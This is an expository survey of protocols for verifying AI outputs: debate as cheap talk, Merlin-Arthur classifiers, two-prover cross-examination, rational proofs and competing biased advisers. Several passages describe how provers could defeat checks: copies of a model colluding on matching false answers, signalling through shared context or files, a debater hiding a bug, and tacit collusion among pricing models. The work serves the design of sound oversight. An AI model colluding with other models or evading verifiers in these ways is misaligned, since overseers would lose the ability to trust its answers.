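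Economists call messages that are free to send and prove nothing "cheap talk". Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, treat competitive debate as cheap talk and show that, whatever rule the judge follows, it has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the debaters' messages carry no information. In the worst equilibrium, even a judge who reasons perfectly makes as many errors as with no debate. Chen and colleagues suggest that in experiments where debate did help, the debaters reached a better equilibrium. But if both debaters know the answer and have to take opposite sides, cheap talk has no better equilibrium. The gains must then come from something the model leaves out, such as evidence the judge can check, or from debaters who play imperfectly.

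*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers speakers who also care about the decision itself. A decision maker has to choose a number that matches the true state of the world, and each expert would like it to be higher or lower by a fixed amount. Consulting two experts who lean in opposite directions always helps, even if neither would reveal anything alone, unless both are extremists, in which case they reveal nothing. A debater rewarded only for winning is as extreme as possible, because it is rewarded for the same verdict whatever the truth is.

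### What breaks the symmetry

Debate can work if the truth affects which messages the debaters can send, or how likely those messages are to persuade the judge. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies the case where debaters can present only genuine evidence. For example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises tend to go with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past rises, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician does not know which side has the 32. Two rival economists know every case, and the politician has time to check only a few.

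Both economists have at least four examples, so the politician can't tell who has more by asking each for four. But the politician can announce an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names, and the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that fits. More generally, the politician can rank all possible submissions at random and pick whoever submits the higher-ranked one. If each economist submits one example, the side with less evidence wins 20% of the time, because it has 8 of the 40 examples. If each submits a set of four, that side has 70 possible sets and its rival has 35,960, so it wins only about 0.2% of the time.

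This rule finds the side with more evidence, which isn't always the right side. It also requires the politician to commit to the ranking in advance. Heckett and Conitzer prove that when the debaters cannot see each other's options, the error in general shrinks only in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' numbers of options. When the debaters can see each other's options, other rules make the error shrink faster than any power of that ratio.

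Opposed interests also help when the speakers choose which investigations to run and must publish the results. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), this competition mostly leads the two sides to reveal the full truth.

Checkable facts can help even if the judge checks very few of them. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the world consists of many separate facts, and each statement reveals one of them. The judge can verify only one fact per debate, but this is enough to deter lies because the opponent can tell the judge which fact to verify. If the answer depends on at most N facts, a debate in which each side makes N statements ends with the truth, since either debater can reveal everything relevant by itself.

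With fewer statements, the debate can fail badly. Suppose a program is correct only if all ten of its modules are, each module has an even chance of being correct, and all ten are in fact correct. Each debater can make five statements. Alice shows that five modules are correct, and Bob uses his turns to state irrelevant facts. The judge then thinks the program is correct with probability 1/32, or about 3%. Bob can also stall by raising unlikely problems that Alice has to use her turns to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of speaking. If the last speaker has a large advantage, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

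A cost of lying also breaks the symmetry between debaters, because only the one on the wrong side needs to lie. In *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), misreporting is costly for two informed speakers with opposed interests, and the decision maker learns some of what they know. The paper also shows that hearing two advocates can be worse than an inquisitorial procedure when the judge cannot fully verify what they say. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that having the speakers report publicly and in turn can remove the remaining distortion. The first report then determines how much the second speaker has to prove, and both report truthfully in the efficient equilibrium.

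The judge's own knowledge helps only if it bears on the arguments. Suppose the judge has a private clue that points to the right answer 60% of the time. For any exchange of messages, the probability of a yes verdict is then at most 0.2 higher when yes is true than when no is true. If no payoff in a zero-sum game changes by more than 0.2, neither does the game's value. The judge can therefore be right at most 60% of the time, which is no better than following the clue and ignoring the debate.

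Suppose the judge has no idea which answer is right but spots 40% of fabrications, and the debater on the wrong side has to fabricate something. The judge rules against anyone caught fabricating and otherwise tosses a coin. This judge is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

### A verifier that does not know who sent the evidence

In a debate, the judge knows which side each message supports. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) withhold this information from the verifier. They aim to build image classifiers whose decisions rest on evidence that people can inspect. The verifier, Arthur, sees only a small part of an image, called a feature. Either a helpful prover, Merlin, or a hostile one, Morgana, has chosen it, and Arthur does not know which. He can name a class or answer "don't know".

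Without Morgana, Arthur and Merlin could agree on a code. Suppose every photograph shows either a boat or an island, and all contain both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for boats and a patch of sky for islands. Arthur would always be right, but an observer could not learn from the patches why his answers were right. Morgana can exploit such a code by sending a patch of sky when the photograph shows a boat.

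The players minimise these losses, averaged over the images:

- Merlin's loss = −log(probability that Arthur names the correct class, given Merlin's feature)
- Morgana's loss = log(probability that Arthur names the correct class or says "don't know", given Morgana's feature)
- Arthur's loss = (1 − γ) × Merlin's loss − γ × Morgana's loss

The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight Arthur gives to not being fooled relative to recognising Merlin's features. At γ = 0 he ignores Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues use values above 0.5.

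The "don't know" option takes away Morgana's easiest trick, which is to send Arthur an uninformative feature. If Arthur had to name a class when shown a patch of sea, he would give one of the two answers, "boat" or "island", with probability at least 1/2. Morgana could then send that patch with photographs of the other class and fool him at least half the time. Because Arthur can abstain, she has to find a feature that points to the wrong class, and a photograph of a boat may not contain one.

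Abstention also changes what Merlin sends. Suppose he and Arthur keep using the sea-and-sky code while Morgana sends the opposite patch each time. If Arthur follows the code with probability t and otherwise abstains, his loss is −(1 − γ) log t − γ log(1 − t), which is lowest at t = 1 − γ. With γ = 2/3, Arthur follows the code a third of the time. Merlin does better by sending part of the boat's hull, which Arthur can accept every time because no photograph of an island contains it.

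Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census data by training a classifier to accept only men. Merlin could show one feature of each person, and was penalised for showing their sex. With γ = 0, Merlin hid it by showing education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated successfully. With γ = 0.67 and the same penalty, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance.

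### How informative the evidence must be

To measure how informative Merlin's features are, Wäldchen and colleagues use their precision. Take a random image, let Merlin choose a feature from it, and then draw another random image that contains the same feature. The precision is the probability that the two images belong to the same class. Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

Precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

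Here ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's features, and ε_s is how often Morgana gets him to name the wrong one. Each rate is averaged over the images in each class, and the higher average is used. Researchers can therefore estimate both on test data, which they could not do with a maximum over all inputs. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on images that contain a feature Merlin would use.

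The last quantity, κ, measures what the paper calls asymmetric feature correlation, which is high when a set of features is concentrated in a few images of one class but spread over many images of the other. In the paper's example, κ is 6. One class has six pictures of a single fish each and one picture of six fruits. The other has six pictures of a single fruit each and one picture of the same six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails, and Morgana can exploit it, only on the two six-object pictures out of 14. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 1/2.

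The bound depends heavily on κ. Suppose that ε_c and ε_s are both 5%, the classes are equal in size and Morgana is as successful as Merlin. The precision is then at least 0.90 if κ is 1 and at least 0.71 if κ is 6. If κ is 20, the bound is 0.44, which is worse than a coin toss. A precision of 0.90 means that Merlin's features carry, on average, at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class.

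Nobody can yet confirm that a real dataset has a small κ. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of features an image can contain, but this is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. They conjecture that even where sets of features that make κ large exist, Merlin would find it computationally hard to discover them. In tests on handwritten digits, the bound calculated as if κ and α were both small always stayed below the measured precision. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but far below it when he could show only a few.

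They also prove a guarantee that does not involve κ but assumes Morgana plays perfectly. If Merlin's strategy lets Arthur limit his failures to a small fraction of images, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some set containing all but that fraction of the images. In the fish and fruit example, this set is the 12 pictures with a single item.

These guarantees depend on Arthur judging each feature by itself. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which every feature is equally common in both classes, so no feature is informative about the class. If Arthur sees only one feature at a time, the best available code has an error rate of 1/3 for each kind of error. If he sees Merlin's and Morgana's features together, as in a debate, he can use a code that classifies every example correctly whatever Morgana sends, so his accuracy no longer shows that the features are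 informative.

The bound also weakens if Morgana is less capable than Merlin. The guaranteed precision at κ = 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.85 if Morgana succeeds half as often as Merlin, and to 0.61 if Morgana succeeds a tenth as often. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use their own Morgana to test a company's hiring classifier, but it would need to be as powerful as the company's Merlin.

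## Provers that share a goal but cannot communicate

In a debate, the judge relies on one prover wanting to expose the other. Two provers can also help a verifier even if both want the claim accepted and are willing to lie for each other, provided the verifier can question them separately. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced this arrangement in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* and compared the provers to two suspects who have carefully prepared a joint alibi. The interrogator keeps them in separate rooms and asks random questions they could not have anticipated. If the alibi is false, some of their answers should conflict.

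### The clause-and-variable test

The standard example uses logical formulas. A formula has variables, which can be true or false, and clauses. Each clause here names three variables and demands a value for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of them has the demanded value. The provers claim that some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause. A single prover could prove this by sending the whole assignment, but the verifier may not have time to read it. With two provers, it needs only four values per round:

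1. The verifier picks a random clause, and then one of that clause's three variables at random.
2. It asks prover 1 for the values of all three variables in the clause, and prover 2 for the value of the chosen variable.
3. The provers pass the round if prover 1's values satisfy the clause and prover 2's value agrees with prover 1's.

If the claim is true, honest provers read their answers from the same satisfying assignment and always pass, so the completeness error is 0.

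Suppose the provers falsely claim that a formula can be satisfied. The formula has variables x, y and z and eight clauses, each ruling out a different one of the eight possible assignments, so every assignment violates exactly one clause. The provers plan to answer as if all three variables were true, which satisfies seven of the clauses, but the eighth requires at least one variable to be false. If prover 1 receives that clause, it has to depart from the plan, perhaps by saying that x is false. Prover 2 doesn't know which clause prover 1 received, so it still answers "true". The verifier catches the lie if it asked prover 2 about x, which has a probability of 1/3. The chance of catching the provers in any one round is therefore 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24.

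*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) gives the argument for any formula. Prover 2 sees only the name of a variable, so its strategy amounts to an assignment, with one value for each variable. If every assignment violates at least 1/8 of the clauses, the verifier has at least a 1/8 chance of picking a clause that prover 2's assignment violates. Prover 1 must then either fail the clause or contradict that assignment on at least one of the three variables, and the verifier notices with probability at least 1/3. According to *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019), the provers can do no better than in the example, where prover 1 changes one value and goes undetected if prover 2 did not receive that variable.

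A lie therefore survives each round with probability at most 23/24. It survives 100 rounds with probability at most (23/24)^100, or about 1.4%, and 325 rounds with probability below one in a million.

The rounds have to happen one after another. If the verifier sends all 100 pairs of questions at once, prover 1 sees every clause before it answers any of them and can adjust its answers to the whole list. By the parallel repetition theorem, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of questions. But in the version that Aaronson and his co-authors quote, the guaranteed rate of decline depends on the cube of the catch rate, and that cube is 1/13,824 here.

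The catch rate also depends on how many clauses the lie affects. If the best assignment violates only one clause in 1,000, the verifier catches the provers with probability 1/3,000 per round, and they survive 100 rounds about 97% of the time. Aaronson and his co-authors therefore have the verifier first rewrite the formula using the PCP theorem. The new formula is satisfiable if the original was; otherwise, every assignment violates at least a fixed share of its clauses. A program with one wrong constant poses the same problem as a formula with few violated clauses, because random questions about its lines would rarely touch the bug. Rewriting also requires a formal statement of the claim, which is missing if the program's specification is in ordinary English.

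### Shared plans and leaked questions

The provers can't improve their chances by using random numbers that they agreed on in advance. In the eight-clause example, they could roll a die before the test and use the result to choose which of the eight assignments to defend in each round. The verifier then couldn't predict which clause the chosen assignment fails to satisfy. But each assignment still gives the provers a 1/24 chance of failing, so their average chance of failing is also 1/24.

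The same reasoning covers any use of shared randomness. Once the provers have drawn their random numbers, each follows a fixed rule, and the verifier catches every pair of fixed rules with probability at least 1/24. The overall probability of catching the provers is an average of these probabilities, so it is also at least 1/24. The argument requires only that the verifier choose its questions independently of the provers' random numbers. Ben-Or and his co-authors accordingly include a shared list of random bits in their definition of the provers.

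Learning each other's questions helps the provers far more. If prover 1 finds out which variable prover 2 received, it can keep the planned value for that variable and change one of the other two to satisfy the clause. The provers then pass every round, no matter how false the claim is.

Even one bit per round from prover 1 to prover 2 is enough to fool the verifier. The provers agree beforehand on any assignment and its opposite, in which every value is reversed. If the first assignment satisfies prover 1's clause, prover 1 sends 0 and both provers answer from that assignment. Otherwise, it sends 1 and both answer from the opposite one, which satisfies the clause because all three variables had the wrong value in the first. The effect of limited communication on multi-prover proofs in general is less clear, as *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) acknowledges.

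In each round, the provers must be apart only from the moment one of them receives a question until both have answered. They may talk between rounds if the verifier draws fresh questions each time, because they cannot predict the next questions from what they learned earlier. Babai, Fortnow and Lund make this point about a similar procedure in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. In the clause test, the catch rate in every round is at least 1/24, whatever happened before.

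Provers that share entangled quantum particles can coordinate their answers more closely than shared random numbers allow, without sending a message. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* contains an unsatisfiable formula for which such provers pass the clause test every time. Models running on ordinary computers can't use this strategy because they don't share entangled particles.

### What the second prover adds

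A polynomial-time verifier can decide the problems in PSPACE with one prover or with two debaters. Babai and his co-authors proved that it can confirm the "yes" answers to every problem in NEXP with two provers that cannot communicate. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

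The extra power comes from forcing the provers to stick to one account. A single prover hears the questions in order and can fit each answer to its earlier ones. With two provers, the verifier can put all of its questions to prover 1 and one of them, picked at random, to prover 2. Prover 2 hears only that question, so its answer can't depend on the others. Its answers to all possible questions therefore form a fixed table, like a written proof that nobody can alter during the test. If the verifier asks 20 questions and prover 1 departs from the table on any of them, comparing the two provers' answers exposes this with probability at least 1/20. The verifier can in effect consult a table too long to write out, while reading only a few entries.

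This works only if the two sets of questions overlap. Aaronson and his co-authors studied verifiers that choose each prover's question independently, and proved that any polynomial number of provers is then no more powerful than one, apart from a polynomial difference in resources. In the clause test, if the formula has 1,000 variables and the verifier picks prover 2's variable without regard to the clause, the variable appears in the clause in only three rounds out of 1,000 on average. In the other rounds, the verifier has nothing to compare.

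The theorem also assumes that the verifier keeps its random choices private and that the provers cannot signal through the timing of their messages. Babai and his co-authors suggest preventing such signals by fixing in advance who sends each message and when. The theorem places no limit on the provers' computing power, so it doesn't show that any real model could do what the provers do.

Two-prover checking already works in software on a smaller scale. The protocol in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* certifies that a formula has no satisfying assignment. On formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than a standard checker that reads the whole proof. The provers, however, took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver.

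### The "mnip" game

Hammond and Adam-Day extend their "nip" game to two provers and call the result "mnip". The verifier talks to each prover through a separate channel. The verifier has the same loss as in nip, and each prover has the same loss as nip's single prover, so both provers gain when the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true.

Their Theorem 11 applies to any problem that has a valid proof system. For such a problem, a set of strategies is a valid multi-prover proof system if and only if it is an approximate correlated Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. "Valid" now means that the bound on soundness error holds for every possible pair of provers.

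The word "correlated" is included because a bad verifier can look safe when judged by an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Suppose the verifier asks two provers about the same loop in a buggy program and accepts if both give the same reassuring account.

| | Prover 2 admits the bug | Prover 2 gives the false account |
|---|---|---|
| Prover 1 admits the bug | Verifier rejects | Verifier rejects |
| Prover 1 gives the false account | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts |

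If both provers admit the bug, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so their strategies form an equilibrium in which the verifier never accepts the program. But the verifier's soundness error is still 1, because two provers that plan together will both give the false account.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore let the provers agree on a joint plan and a shared random signal. Because the provers have the same loss, they never disagree about which plan is best, and the proof treats them as a single player that chooses both strategies. Treating them as a single player is essential because, in the textbook definition of a correlated equilibrium, each player considers changing only its own behaviour, so both provers admitting the bug would count as an equilibrium.

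The rest of the proof follows the one for nip, except that both provers switch together instead of one switching alone. The proof again guarantees only that the total error is below 1.

The provers act as a single player only when they plan. During questioning, each sees the shared signal and its own conversation, but not the other's. Chen, McCauley and Singh point out in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* that if both provers saw every message, the model would reduce to the single-prover case. The shared signal must also exclude the verifier's random choices, or the provers would know the questions in advance.

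### Two copies of one model

Two copies of a language model have the same weights, so each can often predict what the other would say about a line of code. This could let them give matching false answers, even if nobody arranged it. Theorem 11 allows for this, because a valid protocol has to withstand any plan the provers share.

An operator can also erase what a model has been told, which is impossible with a human suspect. If the weights are frozen and each question starts with an empty context, the model's answer can depend only on the question and on chance. The operator could then use one model for both roles, asking for the clause in one session and the variable in another.

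Copies that share a context window can communicate, because each can read the other's questions. Copies can also communicate through a shared memory or a file that both can edit, if one can write to it before the other has answered. The verifier can also leak a question. In one debate transcript that Hammond and Adam-Day print, the verifier begins a question to one prover with "Given the explanation about sorting from Expert_2". This is harmless in a debate, but in cross-examination the prover would learn what the verifier had discussed with the other.

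The verifier can catch a false story only if the provers' answers conflict with each other or with something else it checks. In the clause test, the verifier checks prover 1's values against both the clause and prover 2's answer. Without the check against the clause, the provers could pass with any shared assignment. Copies of a model are especially likely to make the same mistake. If both misread the end point of a loop, the verifier will find no contradiction until it runs the code or reads the loop itself.

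Honest copies may also disagree by accident, so the verifier should tolerate a few failures. If honest provers fail 1% of rounds in the clause test, they will fail an average of 10 rounds in 1,000, while lying provers will fail an average of at least 42. A verifier that accepts when there are fewer than 25 failures then has less than a 1% chance of rejecting honest provers, and less than a 1% chance of accepting lying ones.

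A trained verifier may not learn to ask questions that expose lies. The mnip verifier in Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiments did better than a verifier working alone, but the two transcripts in the paper contain little cross-examination. In the transcript from after training, the verifier asks one prover how a loop builds a fraction and the other whether the order of operations could cause errors. It then asks the first about very large numbers and the second about an equality check. Both provers say that the code is fine, and the verifier accepts. The verifier never asked both provers for the same specific fact, so their answers had little chance of contradicting each other.

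### Collusion in a debate

Debate and cross-examination make nearly opposite demands on the provers:

| | Debate | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Provers hear each other's answers | Needed, so that they can rebut them | Can defeat the test |
| Provers both want the claim accepted | Defeats the debate | Allowed |
| Protection against lies | A rival that wants to win | Separation during questioning |

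Suppose Alice argues for accepting a buggy program and Bob argues for rejecting it. If Bob secretly wants the program accepted too, he can criticise the variable names and leave out the bug. The debate looks real to the judge, but neither debater is trying to expose the bug. Preventing the debaters from communicating would not help, because Bob can keep quiet about the bug without hearing from Alice. Chen, McCauley and Singh similarly distinguish multi-prover proofs, which withstand any collaboration planned in advance, from "refereed games", in which one of two competing provers is honest.

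Agents can also learn to cooperate without agreeing to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "tacit collusion", in which agents settle on a common strategy just by watching each other's actions, and cites evidence of it among petrol-pricing algorithms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines the same risk among language models that set prices. The models cannot send each other messages, but each sees what the others charged in the last 20 periods.

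This evidence applies only partly to debate. Sellers can all gain from high prices because their customers pay for them, but in a zero-sum debate one debater's gain is the other's loss, so two debaters that care only about winning have no shared reason to go easy on each other. They do have one if both also want something that depends on the answer, such as getting the buggy program into use.

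## Provers that are paid for accuracy or have agendas of their own

A debater earns its reward when the judge picks its side, and partnered provers earn theirs when the verifier accepts the claim, whether or not the verdict is true. A verifier that controls the payments can instead pay for accuracy, even on questions it could not answer alone. *Rational proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced this approach. The prover in that paper lies only to increase its payment.

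### Paying for an honest number

Suppose a program accepts 2^20 (about a million) different inputs. The verifier wants to know what fraction of them make it crash, but can run it only once. The prover reports a fraction q. The verifier then picks an input at random, runs the program, and sets y to 1 if it crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The prover receives 1 − (y − q)².

If the program crashes on 70% of inputs, the prover can expect these payments:

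| Report | Payment after a crash (70%) | Payment after no crash (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

If the true fraction is p and the prover reports q, the average payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, so the prover earns the most on average by reporting p, and any error lowers its average payment by the square of that error. The formula is a version of Brier's scoring rule, a standard way to reward forecasters.

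The verifier never confirms the number, and could not do so with a single run of the program. Azar and Micali prove that one message of this kind, containing just the count, is enough for every problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has when each solution is easy to check. With more rounds, a single rational prover can lead the verifier to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the same class that ordinary interactive proofs cover.

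Paying a prover for accuracy gives narrower protection than soundness, which has to hold against every prover. A prover that believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.9 loses only 0.04 in expected payment, so it will report the more alarming 0.9 if it gains more than that from doing so.

### The utility gap

The utility gap is the least a prover loses, on average, by causing a wrong answer, when the largest possible payment is 1. Papers usually quote its reciprocal. The quadratic rule can make this loss tiny. Suppose the question is whether the program ever crashes, and it crashes on exactly one input. A prover that reports 0 instead of 2^−20 changes the answer from yes to no but loses only (2^−20)², or about 10^−12.

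The verifier nearly always draws an input that works, and then the lie, a report of 0, earns the full payment while the honest report earns slightly less. The honest report earns more only if the verifier draws the one bad input. Over 1,000 draws, the lie earns more in total about 99.9% of the time, so a training run of that length would usually reward the wrong answer.

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, point out that a prover's loss from lying grows in proportion to the verifier's budget. In this example, the verifier would have to offer up to 11 billion dollars to make the lie cost one cent. If the loss at a fixed budget shrinks only polynomially with the length of the question, a polynomial budget can keep the loss large.

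Another payment scheme from the same researchers has a much larger gap. It works for any claim that two separated provers can prove by cross-examination. The provers first answer yes or no. If no, they receive 1/2 and the protocol ends. If yes, the verifier cross-examines them and pays 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The standard test lets a false claim through at most a third of the time.

| | Average payment for "yes" | Payment for "no" |
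|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 1 | 1/2 |
| Claim is false | At most 1/3 | 1/2 |

A false "no" costs the provers 1/2 and a false "yes" costs at least 1/6, so the utility gap is at least 1/6 however long the question is. The payments also make a "no" informative. In an ordinary proof system, provers that fail to prove a claim tell the verifier little, because they could have failed on purpose. Here, failing on purpose would cost them half of the largest payment.

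However, the verifier has to run the full cross-examination. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen and colleagues also give a much simpler protocol for the same problems, based on Brier's rule. With this protocol, the verifier's work grows only in proportion to the length of the question, but the gap is exponentially small.

Even a large gap may not pay for the prover's effort. Chen and colleagues warn that a prover may "get lazy" and return a default answer. Under the yes-or-no scheme, a prover that always says no collects 1/2 per claim without doing any work. If 10% of claims are true, a prover that works out every answer earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55 on average. The work adds only 0.05 per claim because the default answer is usually right.

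### Payments and verdicts

The verifier can turn any payment between 0 and 1 into a verdict by accepting the prover's answer with a probability equal to the payment. The utility gap is then the difference between the verifier's chances of accepting the right answer and the wrong answer to the same question. A valid protocol has to separate true claims from false ones across all questions, not only within each one.

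Suppose program A is correct and program B is buggy, and the average payments are:

| | Prover says "correct" | Prover says "buggy" |
|---|---|---|
| Program A (correct) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Program B (buggy) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The correct label earns 0.1 more for both programs, so a prover that maximizes its payment labels both correctly. But if the verifier uses the payments as acceptance probabilities, it accepts the claim "this program is correct" 40% of the time for A, which is correct, and 50% of the time for B, which is not. The completeness error is 0.6 and the soundness error is 0.5, so the protocol is invalid. Chen and colleagues therefore convert a rational proof into an ordinary one only if the payments for all true claims are clearly separated from those for all false ones.

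### What the gap lets a verifier decide

To answer one question, a verifier may first need the answers to k other hard questions. Suppose these are all in NEXP, the class of problems a verifier can check with two separated provers. One prover states all k answers, and the verifier tests one at random. If a single answer is wrong, the verifier finds it with probability 1/k, so the prover's average loss from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k as the number of questions grows.

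Chen and colleagues prove that every scheme has this trade-off when the provers work as a team and share the total payment. The table describes the problems the verifier can decide in terms of the NEXP questions it could ask an infallible source. It also gives the results from *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2019) for provers that each maximise their own payment.

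| Loss from a wrong answer | Provers that share a payment | Provers that each maximise their own |
|---|---|---|
| At least a fixed amount | A fixed number of questions | The same problems |
| At least 1/polynomial | Polynomially many questions, all chosen in advance | Polynomially many questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers |
| Possibly exponentially small | Exponentially many questions of polynomial length | The same problems |

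The middle row differs because a team can gain by answering one question wrongly to get a better one next. Suppose the verifier uses the yes-or-no scheme twice, and its second question depends on the first answer. The right answer to the first question is no. If the provers answer no, the right answer to the second question is also no, and they earn 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If they falsely answer yes, they earn up to 1/3 on the first question, but they then get a second question whose right answer is yes, which earns them 1, for a total of up to 4/3.

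Separate payments remove this temptation. In the protocol for self-interested provers, prover 1 states all the answers, and the verifier checks that they lead to the claimed conclusion. The verifier then picks one question at random and puts it to provers 2 and 3, whose payments depend only on how they handle that question. Prover 1 is paid 1 if its answer agrees with theirs and 0 otherwise. Provers 2 and 3 gain nothing by misleading the verifier about anything else, so they do best by answering correctly, and prover 1 does best by matching them.

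A Nash equilibrium is again too weak, because provers 2 and 3 could be stuck with conflicting answers that neither can repair alone. Chen and colleagues use a stricter concept, which they call a dominant strong sequential equilibrium. It has three requirements:

- Each prover's strategy must be its best choice from every point in the game, even points that play should never reach.
- At such unreached points, the choice must be best whatever the prover believes about how play got there.
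- In every self-contained part of the game, working backwards from the end, the equilibrium must give each prover acting there at least as much as any other equilibrium that has survived so far.

The last requirement rules out the conflicting answers, since provers 2 and 3 both earn more by coordinating on the truth. The utility gap also needs a new definition, because a fall in the total payment might not affect the prover that lied. Chen and colleagues require that, whenever the verifier gets a wrong answer, some prover could have earned noticeably more in a part of the game that play reached.

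In theory, self-interested provers are at least as useful as partners and more useful than rivals. With two rival provers whose messages are private, a verifier can decide only the problems in EXP, which a computer can solve in exponential time. But the advantage over partners depends on the provers keeping their payments separate. If they could agree to share them, they would act as a team again, and the false first answer would be profitable.

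### Competing parties with evidence

The verifier often does not set the provers' rewards. A company's model may give advice that helps the company, whatever the user would like to reward. Economists have studied this problem with human advisers. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when people who want to influence a decision, and who can withhold evidence but not forge it, will reveal everything relevant.

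Suppose a vendor has run ten tests on its program, and the program passed seven. A buyer who knows that the vendor ran ten tests and wants a sale can treat every missing result as a failure. The vendor then does best by showing all seven passes, and the buyer learns the truth from a single interested source. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed.

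A naive buyer who assumes that the results the vendor shows are typical would see seven passes and conclude that the program never fails. Such a buyer needs the vendor to have a rival with access to the same results. The rival gains by revealing failures if the buyer's estimate of the pass rate is too high, and the vendor gains by revealing passes if it is too low, so only the right estimate leaves neither side wanting to correct it.

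This argument assumes that the evidence is genuine, that the buyer can understand it, and that the party hurt by a mistake holds the evidence that corrects it and can present it easily. It also assumes that the two parties' interests are opposed enough that every mistake hurts one of them. If the second company resells the same program, both companies will hide its failures. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated or badly informed decision maker.

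### Advisers whose biases average out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider AI advisers that partly share the user's goals and partly have their own. The advisers need not be direct opponents, and their statements need not be verifiable. The user's protection comes from knowing how each adviser behaves. The game runs as follows:

1. Each AI designer commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will reply at every point of any conversation. All designers commit at the same time.
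2. The user sees these rules and chooses how to question the models.
3. The models learn the facts of the case, the user questions each of them privately, and the user then takes the action that looks best.
4. Everyone receives a payoff, or utility, that depends on the action and the true state of the world.

Collina and colleagues compare the first step to releasing a model with fixed weights. They assume that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's. In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, w_k that are at least 0 and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state y:

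|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here U₁ to U_k are the advisers' utilities and u is the user's. The convex hull is the set of all such weighted averages, so the condition is that the user's utility lies within ε of the hull, apart from a constant. No single adviser's utility has to be close to the user's, and the user doesn't have to know the weights.

The motivating example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose the doctor must prescribe drug A or drug B. Half of the patients do better on A and half on B, but only the models can identify which drug is better for each patient. The right drug gives a patient a benefit of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.6. Each model's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes its company's drug. Each model's utility is therefore highest when the doctor prescribes that drug to every patient.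 But the average of the two models' utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so ε is 0.

Could the models settle on telling the doctor nothing, so that the doctor always prescribes A?

| | Patient's benefit | Model A's payoff | Model B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor always prescribes A | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Doctor prescribes the right drug | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

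Model B's designer would gain by committing to tell the truth, so silence is not an equilibrium. Neither is any other arrangement that leaves the doctor with less than 0.70. The designers' payoffs always add up to twice the patient's benefit plus 0.2, so any change that helps the patient raises the total and must benefit at least one designer.

The main theorem generalises this reasoning to show that, in every Nash equilibrium among the designers, the user's average utility is at least what a single, perfectly aligned adviser could provide, minus 2ε. The factor is 2 because the weighted average may differ from the user's utility by ε both in the equilibrium and after the switch to honesty.

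The provers move first in this game, and a single prover can exploit this, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does. A rival prevents this only if it takes the prosecutor's strategy into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge whose utility is exactly the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty.

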